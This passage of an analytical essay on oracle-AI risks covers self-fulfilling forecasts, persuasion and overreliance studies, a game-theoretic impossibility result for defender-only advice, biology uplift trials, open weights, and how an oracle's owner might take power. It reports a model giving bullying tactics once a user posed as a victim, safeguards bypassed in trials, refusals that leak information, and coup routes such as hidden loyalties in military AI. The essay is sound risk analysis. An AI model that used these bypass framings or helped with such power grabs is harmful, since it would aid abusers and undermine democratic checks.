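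The 10% and 90% forecasts also tie under the Brier score, because an honest forecast of p has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both. Other strictly proper rules may favour one of those two, but none favours the 60% forecast, because they all reward certainty.

A system with no incentive must still give some answer, and if it is repeatedly trained as though outcomes were fixed, that answer depends on where training starts. A first forecast of 59% eventually leads to 10%, and one of 61% leads to 90%. The run then happens because of an accident early in training, although nobody chose it and the oracle gained nothing from it. Consequence invariance doesn't determine the answer either, because its symmetry condition concerns futures that were equally likely under the system's initial beliefs, and a run and a quiet year usually aren't. The theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested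 AI Predictor* limits the chance of a dangerous predictor, but doesn't determine which of several honest forecasts a safe one should give.

Someone could instruct the oracle to choose the self-fulfilling answer with the best consequences, but that would give it a goal, and somebody would have to define "best". The oracle could instead list all three forecasts and let its owner choose which to publish, but then the owner decides whether the bank survives. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such a system only when there is a single honest answer and that answer is desirable. To check this, the owner needs to know how people would respond to every possible forecast, and may have no better way to find out than to ask the oracle.

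### How far do AI answers move people?

The more strongly people respond to what the oracle says, the greater these dangers are. Nobody has measured that response for a superhuman forecaster, but researchers have measured how much conversations with current AI systems change people's opinions.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. One of the most persuasive models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by about 12 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would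 move opinions by 16 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In a follow-up to the first experiment, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but this also made them less accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive, because telling another model to invent facts didn't help it persuade people. So an honest oracle might be just as persuasive, because it knows so much.

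*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts persuaded 6,923 participants in 18,978 conversations. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues and had been paid to prepare for about eight hours, but the AI systems still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate test, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

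The lead depended on how much the AI could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words and delayed its replies by a minute and a half, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This gives some support to limiting the length of an oracle's answers. But 50 words can convey far more than a choice from Armstrong's short list, and at that length the AI was still as persuasive as the best people in the study. Its effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. That would hardly matter in a bank run, because depositors need to believe the forecast for only a day or two.

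In these experiments, people had agreed to discuss a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and randomly divided 3,160 American voters into groups. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against one group's views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved the group's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved a comparison group by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden arguments had few chances to work, since 40% of the group never encountered one. That group was also less willing to keep using the chatbot.

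An oracle that tried to slip politics into answers about other things might do equally badly. But a user who asks it whether a bank is safe has already raised the subject and wants an answer. The open conversation is therefore the closer comparison, although those chatbots were told to argue for one side and an oracle isn't.

None of this shows how persuasive a superintelligence would be. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training with ten times as much computing power makes a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. But that trend comes from existing models, and a system that understood people much better than any human does might find methods no current model uses. There may also be a limit to how far anyone can be talked out of an opinion, in which case extra intelligence would make less difference.

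### Do people question the answer?

A depositor who simply believes the oracle doesn't need persuading. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answers with little scrutiny. In three experiments with 1,372 people, they gave participants reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is often wrong, and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant answered correctly. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, when the 359 participants in one experiment consulted the assistant, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave found that paying people for correct answers didn't eliminate the problem.

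Access to AI also makes people less willing to admit they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%.

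In a later experiment, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. When participants won or lost ten cents on each answer, they consulted the AI less and got more answers right, but still did worse than people without access to it. Depositors with their savings at risk might check more carefully than people with ten cents at stake, but they might also have less time.

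Both studies deliberately gave bad advice to show that people relied too much on the AI. Following an oracle's advice would usually be sensible if it were nearly always right, so people would probably rely on it even more. That would make its mistakes harder to catch and its forecasts more likely to change events.

People may even respond to a prediction that they haven't seen. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered participants two boxes, one holding a dollar and the other holding either three dollars or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only the second. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and had put money in the second box only if it expected them to leave the first. Their choice could no longer change the contents, so taking both always paid a dollar more. Yet more than 40% gave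 up the certain dollar, compared with 15% to 26% when a random process had filled the second box.

The four experiments involved 1,305 people altogether. In the last one, participants played five rounds and learned the result of each. The supposed AI made the same prediction every time, but its accuracy rose from 51% to 59% because people changed their behaviour, which makes this a fairly mild self-fulfilling prediction. The change came from the group the AI always predicted would take both boxes. Their second box was always empty, so they had a good reason to start taking the dollar.

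The AI in these experiments did not predict anything, and in a related test with imaginary situations, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect. People evidently respond to a forecaster's authority as well as its ability. An oracle with years of accurate public forecasts would have both, but no experiment has yet tested how people respond to one.

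## Whether answers can help defenders without helping attackers

Defenders and attackers often need the same information, so an owner may not be able to prevent misuse by having an oracle give only answers that are useful for defence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, by Ida Mattsson and 13 colleagues, starts with an everyday example. They asked Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, how to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. They then said they suspected a coworker of trying to make them unhappy and asked what to look out for, and it listed tactics such as correcting someone publicly over small things. A bully could get the same list by pretending to be a victim.

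The researchers asked the model for a cleverer answer that would help victims without helping bullies. It replied that no answer could work only for sincere people, but that it could get close by leaving out what a bully would want. It suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague. This advice is safer but may be less useful to a real victim. Mattsson and colleagues used game theory to find out whether a sufficiently capable oracle could always avoid that loss of usefulness.

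### A game with a shared adviser

In the model, a defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game, so whatever one gains, the other loses. Both know the rules and the stakes, but the game may be too complicated for them to work out how best to play. An oracle can work this out, but it can't tell who is asking, so the attacker can learn whatever the oracle tells the defender.

For example, suppose a guard can protect either a bank or a museum, and a thief can raid either. He gets $3 million from an unguarded bank, $1 million from an unguarded museum and nothing from a guarded building. If the guard always protected the bank, the thief would always raid the museum. Her best plan is to choose at random, protecting the bank three-quarters of the time. The thief then gets $750,000 on average whichever building he raids. Any other plan would let him average more by picking the right building.

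This takes a line of algebra with two buildings. It takes much longer when each side has thousands of options, mainly because the players have to find out which options are worth using.

Mattsson and colleagues proved that these three statements can't all be true:

- In every game, the oracle gives the defender enough information to calculate her best plan.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't calculate his own best plan.
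- The advice is public, so the attacker gets everything that the defender gets.

Any two of the statements can be true together if the attacker can't always find his best plan without help. The oracle could give the defender her plan in private, give it to everyone, or stay silent.

### How the defender's plan reveals the attacker's

The proof relies on the fact that in almost all zero-sum games, anyone who knows one side's best plan can easily calculate the other's. Suppose the attacker learns the defender's plan. He works out how well each of his options would do against it and keeps only those that tie for best. He then solves a set of equations to find how often to use each one, based on the fact that his best plan leaves the defender with nothing to gain by changing how she mixes her own options.

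In the example, let q be the chance that the thief raids the bank. The guard expects to lose 1 − q million dollars if she is at the bank and 3q million if she is at the museum. The thief's best plan makes these equal:

$$1-q = 3q, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \tfrac14.$$

Larger games have more equations, but they still have exactly one solution unless the payoffs contain coincidences. Changing the payoffs by tiny random amounts removes these coincidences.

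Many processors can share the work of solving the equations and finish quickly. Most computer scientists believe that finding a best plan from scratch can't be split up to finish as quickly, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. The theorem covers an attacker who can solve the equations and calculate anything the defender can, but who may be unable to find a best plan from scratch. If the common belief is wrong, the attacker can find his best plan without the oracle, so withholding advice achieves nothing.

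A similar result holds for a game in which the defender divides resources of unequal strength between two targets. The hard part is finding out whether she can divide them exactly equally, and nobody knows a method that always does this quickly when there are many resources. The attacker also needs to know, because he should attack one particular target two-thirds of the time if an equal division exists and half the time otherwise. Once he sees the defender's best plan, he knows which case he is in.

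Public advice need not leave the defender worse off, because the guard's plan limits her average loss to $750,000 however clever the thief is. With more buildings to choose from, though, a confused thief might pick a poor target and steal less, and public advice takes that advantage away from her.

The theorem concerns perfect help in every game, so an oracle might still be able to give the defender a fairly good plan without giving the attacker what he needs. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender, so a government with far more computing power than its attackers might be able to use a public hint that they can't.

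### Publishing only part of what the oracle knows

People sometimes lack facts rather than computing power. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game in which a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places. The defender and the attacker each search one place. If only one of them finds the treasure, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2.

If both guess, each gets 1/2 on average. If the oracle privately tells the defender where the treasure is, she always finds it. Half the time the attacker guesses correctly too and they share it, and half the time she gets it all, so her average is

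$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac34.$$

If the oracle tells everyone, both players go to the right place and she is back to 1/2. No other public message would help her either, because the rules are the same for both players.

In other games, an oracle can help the defender by publishing only some of what it knows. One example has four equally likely situations. In two of them, only the defender's choice matters, and she gets 1 if she chooses correctly and 0 otherwise. In the other two, only the attacker's choice matters, and she gets 0 if he chooses correctly and 1 otherwise. With no information, or with full information for everyone, she averages 1/2. If the oracle instead announces the situation only when her choice matters, she always gets 1 in those two situations and still averages 1/2 in the others. Her overall average rises to 3/4, and the attacker's falls to 1/4.

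An oracle can sometimes help defenders in public, if some facts are useful only to them. For example, a health ministry could announce that an existing drug works against a virus, and this would be of little use to someone trying to spread it. Software companies try something similar when they tell customers to install an update without describing the flaw it fixes, although attackers can sometimes find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one.

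Finding the best message can be very hard, even in fairly simple security games. Someone also has to decide who counts as the defender, and the two sides can switch roles. For example, a threatened country that asks for protection becomes the attacker if it uses the AI's advice to sabotage its enemy first.

### When the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed

Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because "helpful" and "harmful" have precise meanings there, not because they thought most real conflicts were zero-sum. A thief usually wants money and doesn't care whether the victim suffers, and both sides can lose a war. In such cases the same information may help both sides. For example, proof that a defence is strong may persuade an attacker not to attack.

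But an oracle that publishes only good news can make the defender worse off. In one of their examples, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an oracle, he settles for a minor attack, which leaves her with a payoff of 2. An oracle that knows her strength and always tries to help her will announce that she is strong when she is, so the attacker stays away and she gets 3. If she is weak, it keeps quiet. The attacker knows how the oracle works, so he concludes from its silence that she is weak and launches a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

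She would be better off if the oracle could commit in advance to saying nothing in either case. Without that commitment, it would always have an incentive to speak when the defender is strong.

An oracle's refusals can reveal information for the same reason. LawZero's guardrail, for instance, withholds an answer that would make some harm much more likely. If a user asks whether each of ten poison recipes would work, and the oracle answers "no" to nine and refuses the other, the user can guess which to try. The guardrail wouldn't count this harm, because it compares the effect of answering with the effect of refusing. The owner could have the oracle refuse all ten questions, but then a doctor who needed a harmless "no" wouldn't get one.

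### Finding out who is asking

The theorem no longer applies if the oracle can give defenders private advice. The oracle's owner could vet users, as AI companies already do for some of their strongest models, although this gives more power to the few who have access. The oracle could also encrypt an answer so that only a known defender can read it.

If the oracle doesn't know who the user is, it could ask. Mattsson and colleagues suggest questions that a real victim could answer easily, such as what the coworker has already done and how it felt. An attacker would have to invent answers and might take longer to reply. But attackers can prepare, and some might behave well for months to get one valuable answer. How well this works depends on what the oracle can verify and how hard it is to pretend.

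The owner could also make the advice slightly worse for everyone, but customers would dislike this and competitors would have a reason not to do it.

### How much AI has helped novices with biology

Game theory can't show how much a real attacker gains from AI. Researchers have tried to measure this gain for biological weapons by comparing people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. The results depend a good deal on the task.

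In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4, to make it harder to steal and harder to use for catastrophic harm (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). A small trial had helped persuade the company to do so. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, those who also had the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%.

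Every participant still made critical mistakes. Anthropic had judged that an improvement of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times would add significant risk. The improvement with Opus 4 was about 2.5 times. Because that was close to 2.8 and the groups were small, Anthropic adopted the safeguards as a precaution.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a larger effect. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten alternated between working with AI and without it, and the researchers randomly assigned each of the other 47 to one condition. Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four sets of problems that experts had also tried, novices with AI beat experts who had no AI.

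The AI systems often did better alone than novices did with their help, so people weren't yet using the systems' full abilities. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the systems' safeguards.

A much larger study found no clear effect in biology. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 people with little or no relevant training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased AI model and others an ordinary search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people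 wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one.

Only the radiological plans passed this test. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when retested. In biology, experts rated the model's instructions as at least expert-level in 19% of the plans people made with it, but the plans weren't materially better than those made with a search engine.

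These results may not contradict each other. Gupta and colleagues graded whole plans by a strict standard, while Zhang and colleagues marked answers to specific problems. The studies also used different models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that such results are sensitive to the choice of participants, tasks and time limits, and that people often base decisions on them without knowing where a study's assumptions stop applying.

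None of these people had to do anything in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial that tested laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without their safety filters. For eight weeks, the participants attempted harmless tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

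AI may have helped with individual tasks. On one basic task, growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and across the tasks people with AI tended to get further before they stopped. When the researchers combined all the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. But the data were consistent with anything from AI making success 26% less likely to making it 2.6 times as likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

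The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected about 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it to complete the core sequence. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial couldn't measure whether AI would have helped people acquire one.

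An earlier Anthropic pilot also found no benefit from using AI, but it involved only eight people and fairly basic tasks. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI. This suggests that a lack of practical skill may be less of a barrier than many people assume, at least for simple procedures.

All these trials tested novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. The AI was also far from superintelligent, and some of it was more than a year old by late 2026. Hong and colleagues' result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about an oracle that could immediately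 explain from a photograph why an experiment failed.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, so that it has nothing harmful to reveal. The Chinese company Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it didn't want to increase what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the material still solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with it.

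The model therefore failed twice as many tasks, 19% instead of 9.5%. But its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved just 33.3%, so leaving out the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement. The rest presumably came from better programming and reasoning, which the company wanted to keep. An attacker who found Moonshot's model too limited could also download V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival Chinese company DeepSeek that scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

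An article in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) makes the same point about chemistry. A system that can reason like a PhD chemist will also be able to reason about explosives, because both require the same knowledge. The article therefore treats whether a model can help a terrorist and whether it will as separate questions, and assumes that all leading models will eventually be able to help.

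For a superintelligence, the problem would probably be worse. Removing a fact helps only if the system can't work it out from the rest of what it knows, and people would build it to work things out. Leaving out material could still delay some harmful answers or make them less reliable. But removing enough to make a difference might also remove what defenders need, since people who fix software have to understand how attacks on it work.

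### What changes when anyone can download the model

If an oracle stays on its owner's computers, the owner can filter answers, ban users, keep records for investigators and fix a safeguard after someone finds a way around it. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the oracle on their own computers and leave out any separate filter, and the owner can't see their questions or take the weights back.

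Only the refusals that the model learned in training remain. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. These refusals will stop some casual users, but not someone with the skill to retrain the model. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals, although users can give the model documents or train it on them. Removing material is therefore more worthwhile for an open model than for a closed one, even if the effect is small.

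Theft has much the same result as release. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls that protect its model weights.

Open models can also undermine the limits on closed ones. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. If a company restricts a dangerous ability to vetted users, others may be able to get it from an open model within a year. Defenders could fix software in that time, but they could not build many vaccine factories. The institute called the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

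Open weights help defenders too, because defenders can study the model and use it without anyone's permission. But a developer who releases an oracle's weights can't later restrict it to defenders. In the theorem's terms, the release makes all of the oracle's advice public.

### Could one harmful answer be enough?

A filter that stops nearly all harmful answers may still be inadequate if one answer can do enormous damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't un-invent it.

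He illustrated this by imagining that nuclear weapons had been easy to make from just glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people might then have destroyed a city each, for reasons such as hatred, extortion, delusion or curiosity. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have struggled to keep the method secret, because to persuade colleagues to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to explain why, which would have spread the idea further.

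Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless governments become far better at preventing crime within their borders and at cooperating with each other. He defined devastation as killing at least 15% of the world's population or cutting the global economy by more than half for over a decade. He didn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

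An attack that does more damage can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. Bostrom imagined a world where a team of five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead release a disease that killed billions, he thought civilisation would probably last only a few years. He expected that there would always be a very small number of people who wanted to do this, and called them the "apocalyptic residual".

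An oracle could make a black ball more likely by finding in an afternoon what scientists might not have found for decades. People could also deliberately ask it for one. The owner would then need a filter that never failed on that subject, and other owners would need one too.

This also limits how much good advice can help defenders. The guard in the earlier example loses $750,000 on average even when she plays perfectly, because attacking is profitable in that game. In a vulnerable world, even the defender's best plan ends in disaster, so helping both sides equally doesn't protect her.

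### Materials, skill and time

People can know how to do something and still be unable to do it. The basic idea of a nuclear bomb has been public for decades, but a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom noted in 2019 that only nine states had nuclear weapons and that no other group was believed ever to have had one. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda had tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

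The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world is becoming more like the one with easy nuclear weapons. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs, computers or any other such weapon, though many people say they can. The lack of such a trend would be reassuring about gradual change, but less so about an invention that nobody has made yet.

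A simple calculation shows how much the physical obstacles matter. Suppose an attack has four stages, which are making a plan, getting the materials, doing the laboratory work and avoiding the police. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each, the chance of getting through them all is

$$0.1^4 = 0.0001,$$

or 1 in 10,000. An oracle that supplies a perfect plan raises this to 1 in 1,000. That is ten times as high but still low, and each attempt takes time and gives the police a chance to notice. If the oracle also coaches the attacker through the laboratory work and raises the chance of success there to 50%, the overall chance becomes 1 in 200.

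The total risk also depends on how many people try. Suppose ten people attempt an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.001. If easier planning persuades 1,000 people to try, each with a 1 in 200 chance, the expected number is 5. So an oracle could have a large effect on the world even if its effect on each attacker is modest, especially if people who used to give up at the planning stage now continue. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

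Some of the obstacles are also getting smaller. Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that custom DNA was getting cheaper and that standard kits and equipment were easy to buy. But governments can still control materials after the information is public. Bostrom suggested licensing amateur biology, checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else. These measures would work even against an attacker who already had a perfect answer from an oracle. Cyberattacks offer fewer opportunities for such controls, so defenders have to fix the software before someone uses the answer.

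## Whether answers alone are enough to take power

A government or large company that owns an oracle would have much less trouble finding the materials, skill and time that a lone attacker lacks. But it can't count on everyone to obey, perhaps not even its own employees.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists "misuse for seizing power" separately from terrorism and from AI systems that act on goals of their own. His thought experiment is a country of 50 million geniuses, which a dictator or a company might control. Besides answering questions, these geniuses order materials, direct experiments and work for weeks without supervision. An oracle's owner would have to find people to do all of that.

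### How large a lead is decisive?

An owner can be the strongest and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets it dominate all rivals. Its rivals can join forces, or they can catch up before it uses its lead. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it had only about 50 bombs as late as 1948, and it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

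Taking over a single country requires less, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that it could still lead to control of the world if the country were ahead in AI. Its new rulers might stop other countries from building powerful AI, develop weapons as important as nuclear ones, or keep their economy growing faster than everyone else's. The AI in their argument can control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers, which an oracle can't do. An oracle's owner would have to get ahead through better technology, strategy or forecasts.

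### Better technology

An oracle might design a new weapon in an afternoon, but the oracle's owner would still have to build it. Suppose a weapon normally takes four years to design and six to test and manufacture. The oracle would cut the total from ten years to about six. The owner could also ask for a design that is easier to build, but setting up factories, fuel supplies and test ranges would still take time.

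They would also be hard to hide. Davidson and colleagues point out that building a large military force today takes many people a long time, so others would notice a private army and stop it. They fear that AI will remove this obstacle, because robots could manufacture weapons without any workers who might talk. Someone who had only an oracle would still need those workers.

Software is the main exception, because a few people can use an attack program as soon as it exists. Davidson and colleagues describe a future in which armies rely on autonomous weapons, many of them designed by the same AI and sharing the same flaws. Someone who found those flaws could disable some of the weapons and take control of others. An oracle could find them, so its owner could carry out the attack without having any robots. The danger depends on how far the victim has automated its forces, because human soldiers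 can ask who is giving the orders, which makes them harder to take over.

### Better strategy

A small group can take over a government. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. According to Davidson and colleagues, 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 did the same in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small groups like these win when the rest of the army stays out, often because it believes the coup has already succeeded.

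An oracle could advise plotters on when to move and what to announce. It could also help them choose whom to trust. Suppose they need to approach 20 officers, and each has a 10% chance of reporting them. The chance that nobody does is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

If the oracle can pick out 20 officers who each have only a 1% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none of them reports it rises to about 82%. The plotters still need the same number of people, but they are much less likely to approach someone who would report them. The oracle would need a lot of information about the officers, which a head of state or a large technology company might have.

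Established democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An elected leader may have more success removing the checks on their power one at a time, as leaders did in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland without help from AI. Davidson and colleagues expect AI advisers to be good at finding legal loopholes, forming alliances and winning elections by large margins. An oracle could help in all these ways, because it would only need to give advice.

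### Better forecasts

The value of a forecast is easiest to calculate when people can bet on it. Suppose a contract pays $1 if some event happens, and it costs 50 cents because traders think the chance is 50%. The oracle tells its owner that the chance is really 60%. If the owner stakes a fraction f of its money, a win multiplies the money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is

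$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f).$$

This is highest when f = 0.2, where it is about 0.02. An owner who stakes 20% of its money each time therefore typically gains about 2% per bet, so its money grows about 7.5-fold over 100 bets. An owner who stakes 40% each time typically loses money slowly, even though the oracle is right about the odds. Even with the best stake, there is about an 18% chance of having less money after 100 bets than at the start.

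At this rate, $1 million would become $1 trillion after about 690 bets. But the last bets would be around $200 billion each, and the owner's buying would push up the price long before that. If the price rises to 55 cents, the owner's advantage over the market halves, the best stake falls to 11%, and the growth rate falls to a quarter of what it was, about 0.5% per bet or 1.7-fold over 100 bets.

Someone may already have reached this limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports a conversation with a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. He said he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already taken the easy money and other people with similar systems were competing for what was left.

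The stock market is far larger, so an oracle could make its owner much richer there. But governments can tax the winnings, freeze the accounts or ban the trading. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so even a trillion-dollar fortune wouldn't let its owner outspend a major state for long. The owner could hire people to build and fight, but they could quit or refuse.

### How good is AI at forecasting?

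By late 2026, AI forecasts were about as good as those of the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026.

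Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. The choice of bots for the team also mattered, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points.

Other comparisons also suggest a tie. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) bases its conclusion partly on extrapolation, because the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) withdrew an earlier claim that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, noted that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August. Bots finished first and second when the cup ended in September.

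AI has a bigger lead in speed and cost. Astral Codex Ten asked one system how likely respiratory infections such as colds were to halve in the US by 2040. The system read more than 200 sources and answered 7% after five minutes, for $8. A human forecaster gave 5% to 10%. A team of professionals might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. The owner of such a system could therefore look for mistaken prices in thousands of markets at once, even with judgement no better than the best people's.

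A superintelligence might not forecast much more accurately than trained people. Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because their outcomes depend so much on chance. If they are right, political forecasts would give an oracle's owner little advantage over a government with good analysts. The results so far fit a ceiling at about the human level, but they also fit a steady rise that happened to reach that level in 2026.

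Rivals can also make themselves harder to predict. If a country rolls dice to decide which of its ports to defend, no forecaster can know its choice in advance. This doesn't work for everything, because a country can't sensibly decide at random whether to make peace. An owner that knew in advance what its rivals would accept could get more out of every negotiation without giving anyone an order they might refuse.

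### Which routes need AI workers?

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI and two more conventional routes to power. The six routes differ in how much of the work AI does, and so in what an oracle could contribute.

| Route | Does it need AI workers? | What an oracle could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Robot forces that obey one leader | Yes, in place of soldiers | Arguments for giving that leader control |
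| Military AI with a secret loyalty | Yes, in place of soldiers | Ways to hide the loyalty |
| Hacking automated weapons | Yes, but the victim has already deployed them | The flaws to exploit |
| Quickly and secretly building a private force | Yes, because human workers might talk | Weapon designs |
| Conventional coup | No | Whom to recruit, when to move and what to announce |
| Gradual removal of checks by a head of state | No, although they would help | Legal loopholes and political strategy |

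The most plausible routes with a pure oracle are therefore the last two, plus hacking where armies have already automated. The first two also become possible if someone else builds military robots and the oracle's owner can influence how the robots work. For example, a president could ask an oracle how to persuade a parliament that the president alone should command the new robots.

The difference also matters after a coup. Davidson and colleagues worry that a ruler with AI workers could ignore strikes, replace even close allies and stay in power indefinitely. A ruler who has only an oracle still needs people to grow food, collect taxes and guard the palace. The oracle might predict an uprising, but people would have to put it down. Rulers who depend on people can also lose power in ordinary ways, such as elections. Poland's governing party, for instance, spent years weakening the courts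 but still lost its majority in the 2023 election.

### When can people still refuse?

Plans often fail because somebody won't carry them out. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals had alerted the public, and Nixon resigned the following August.

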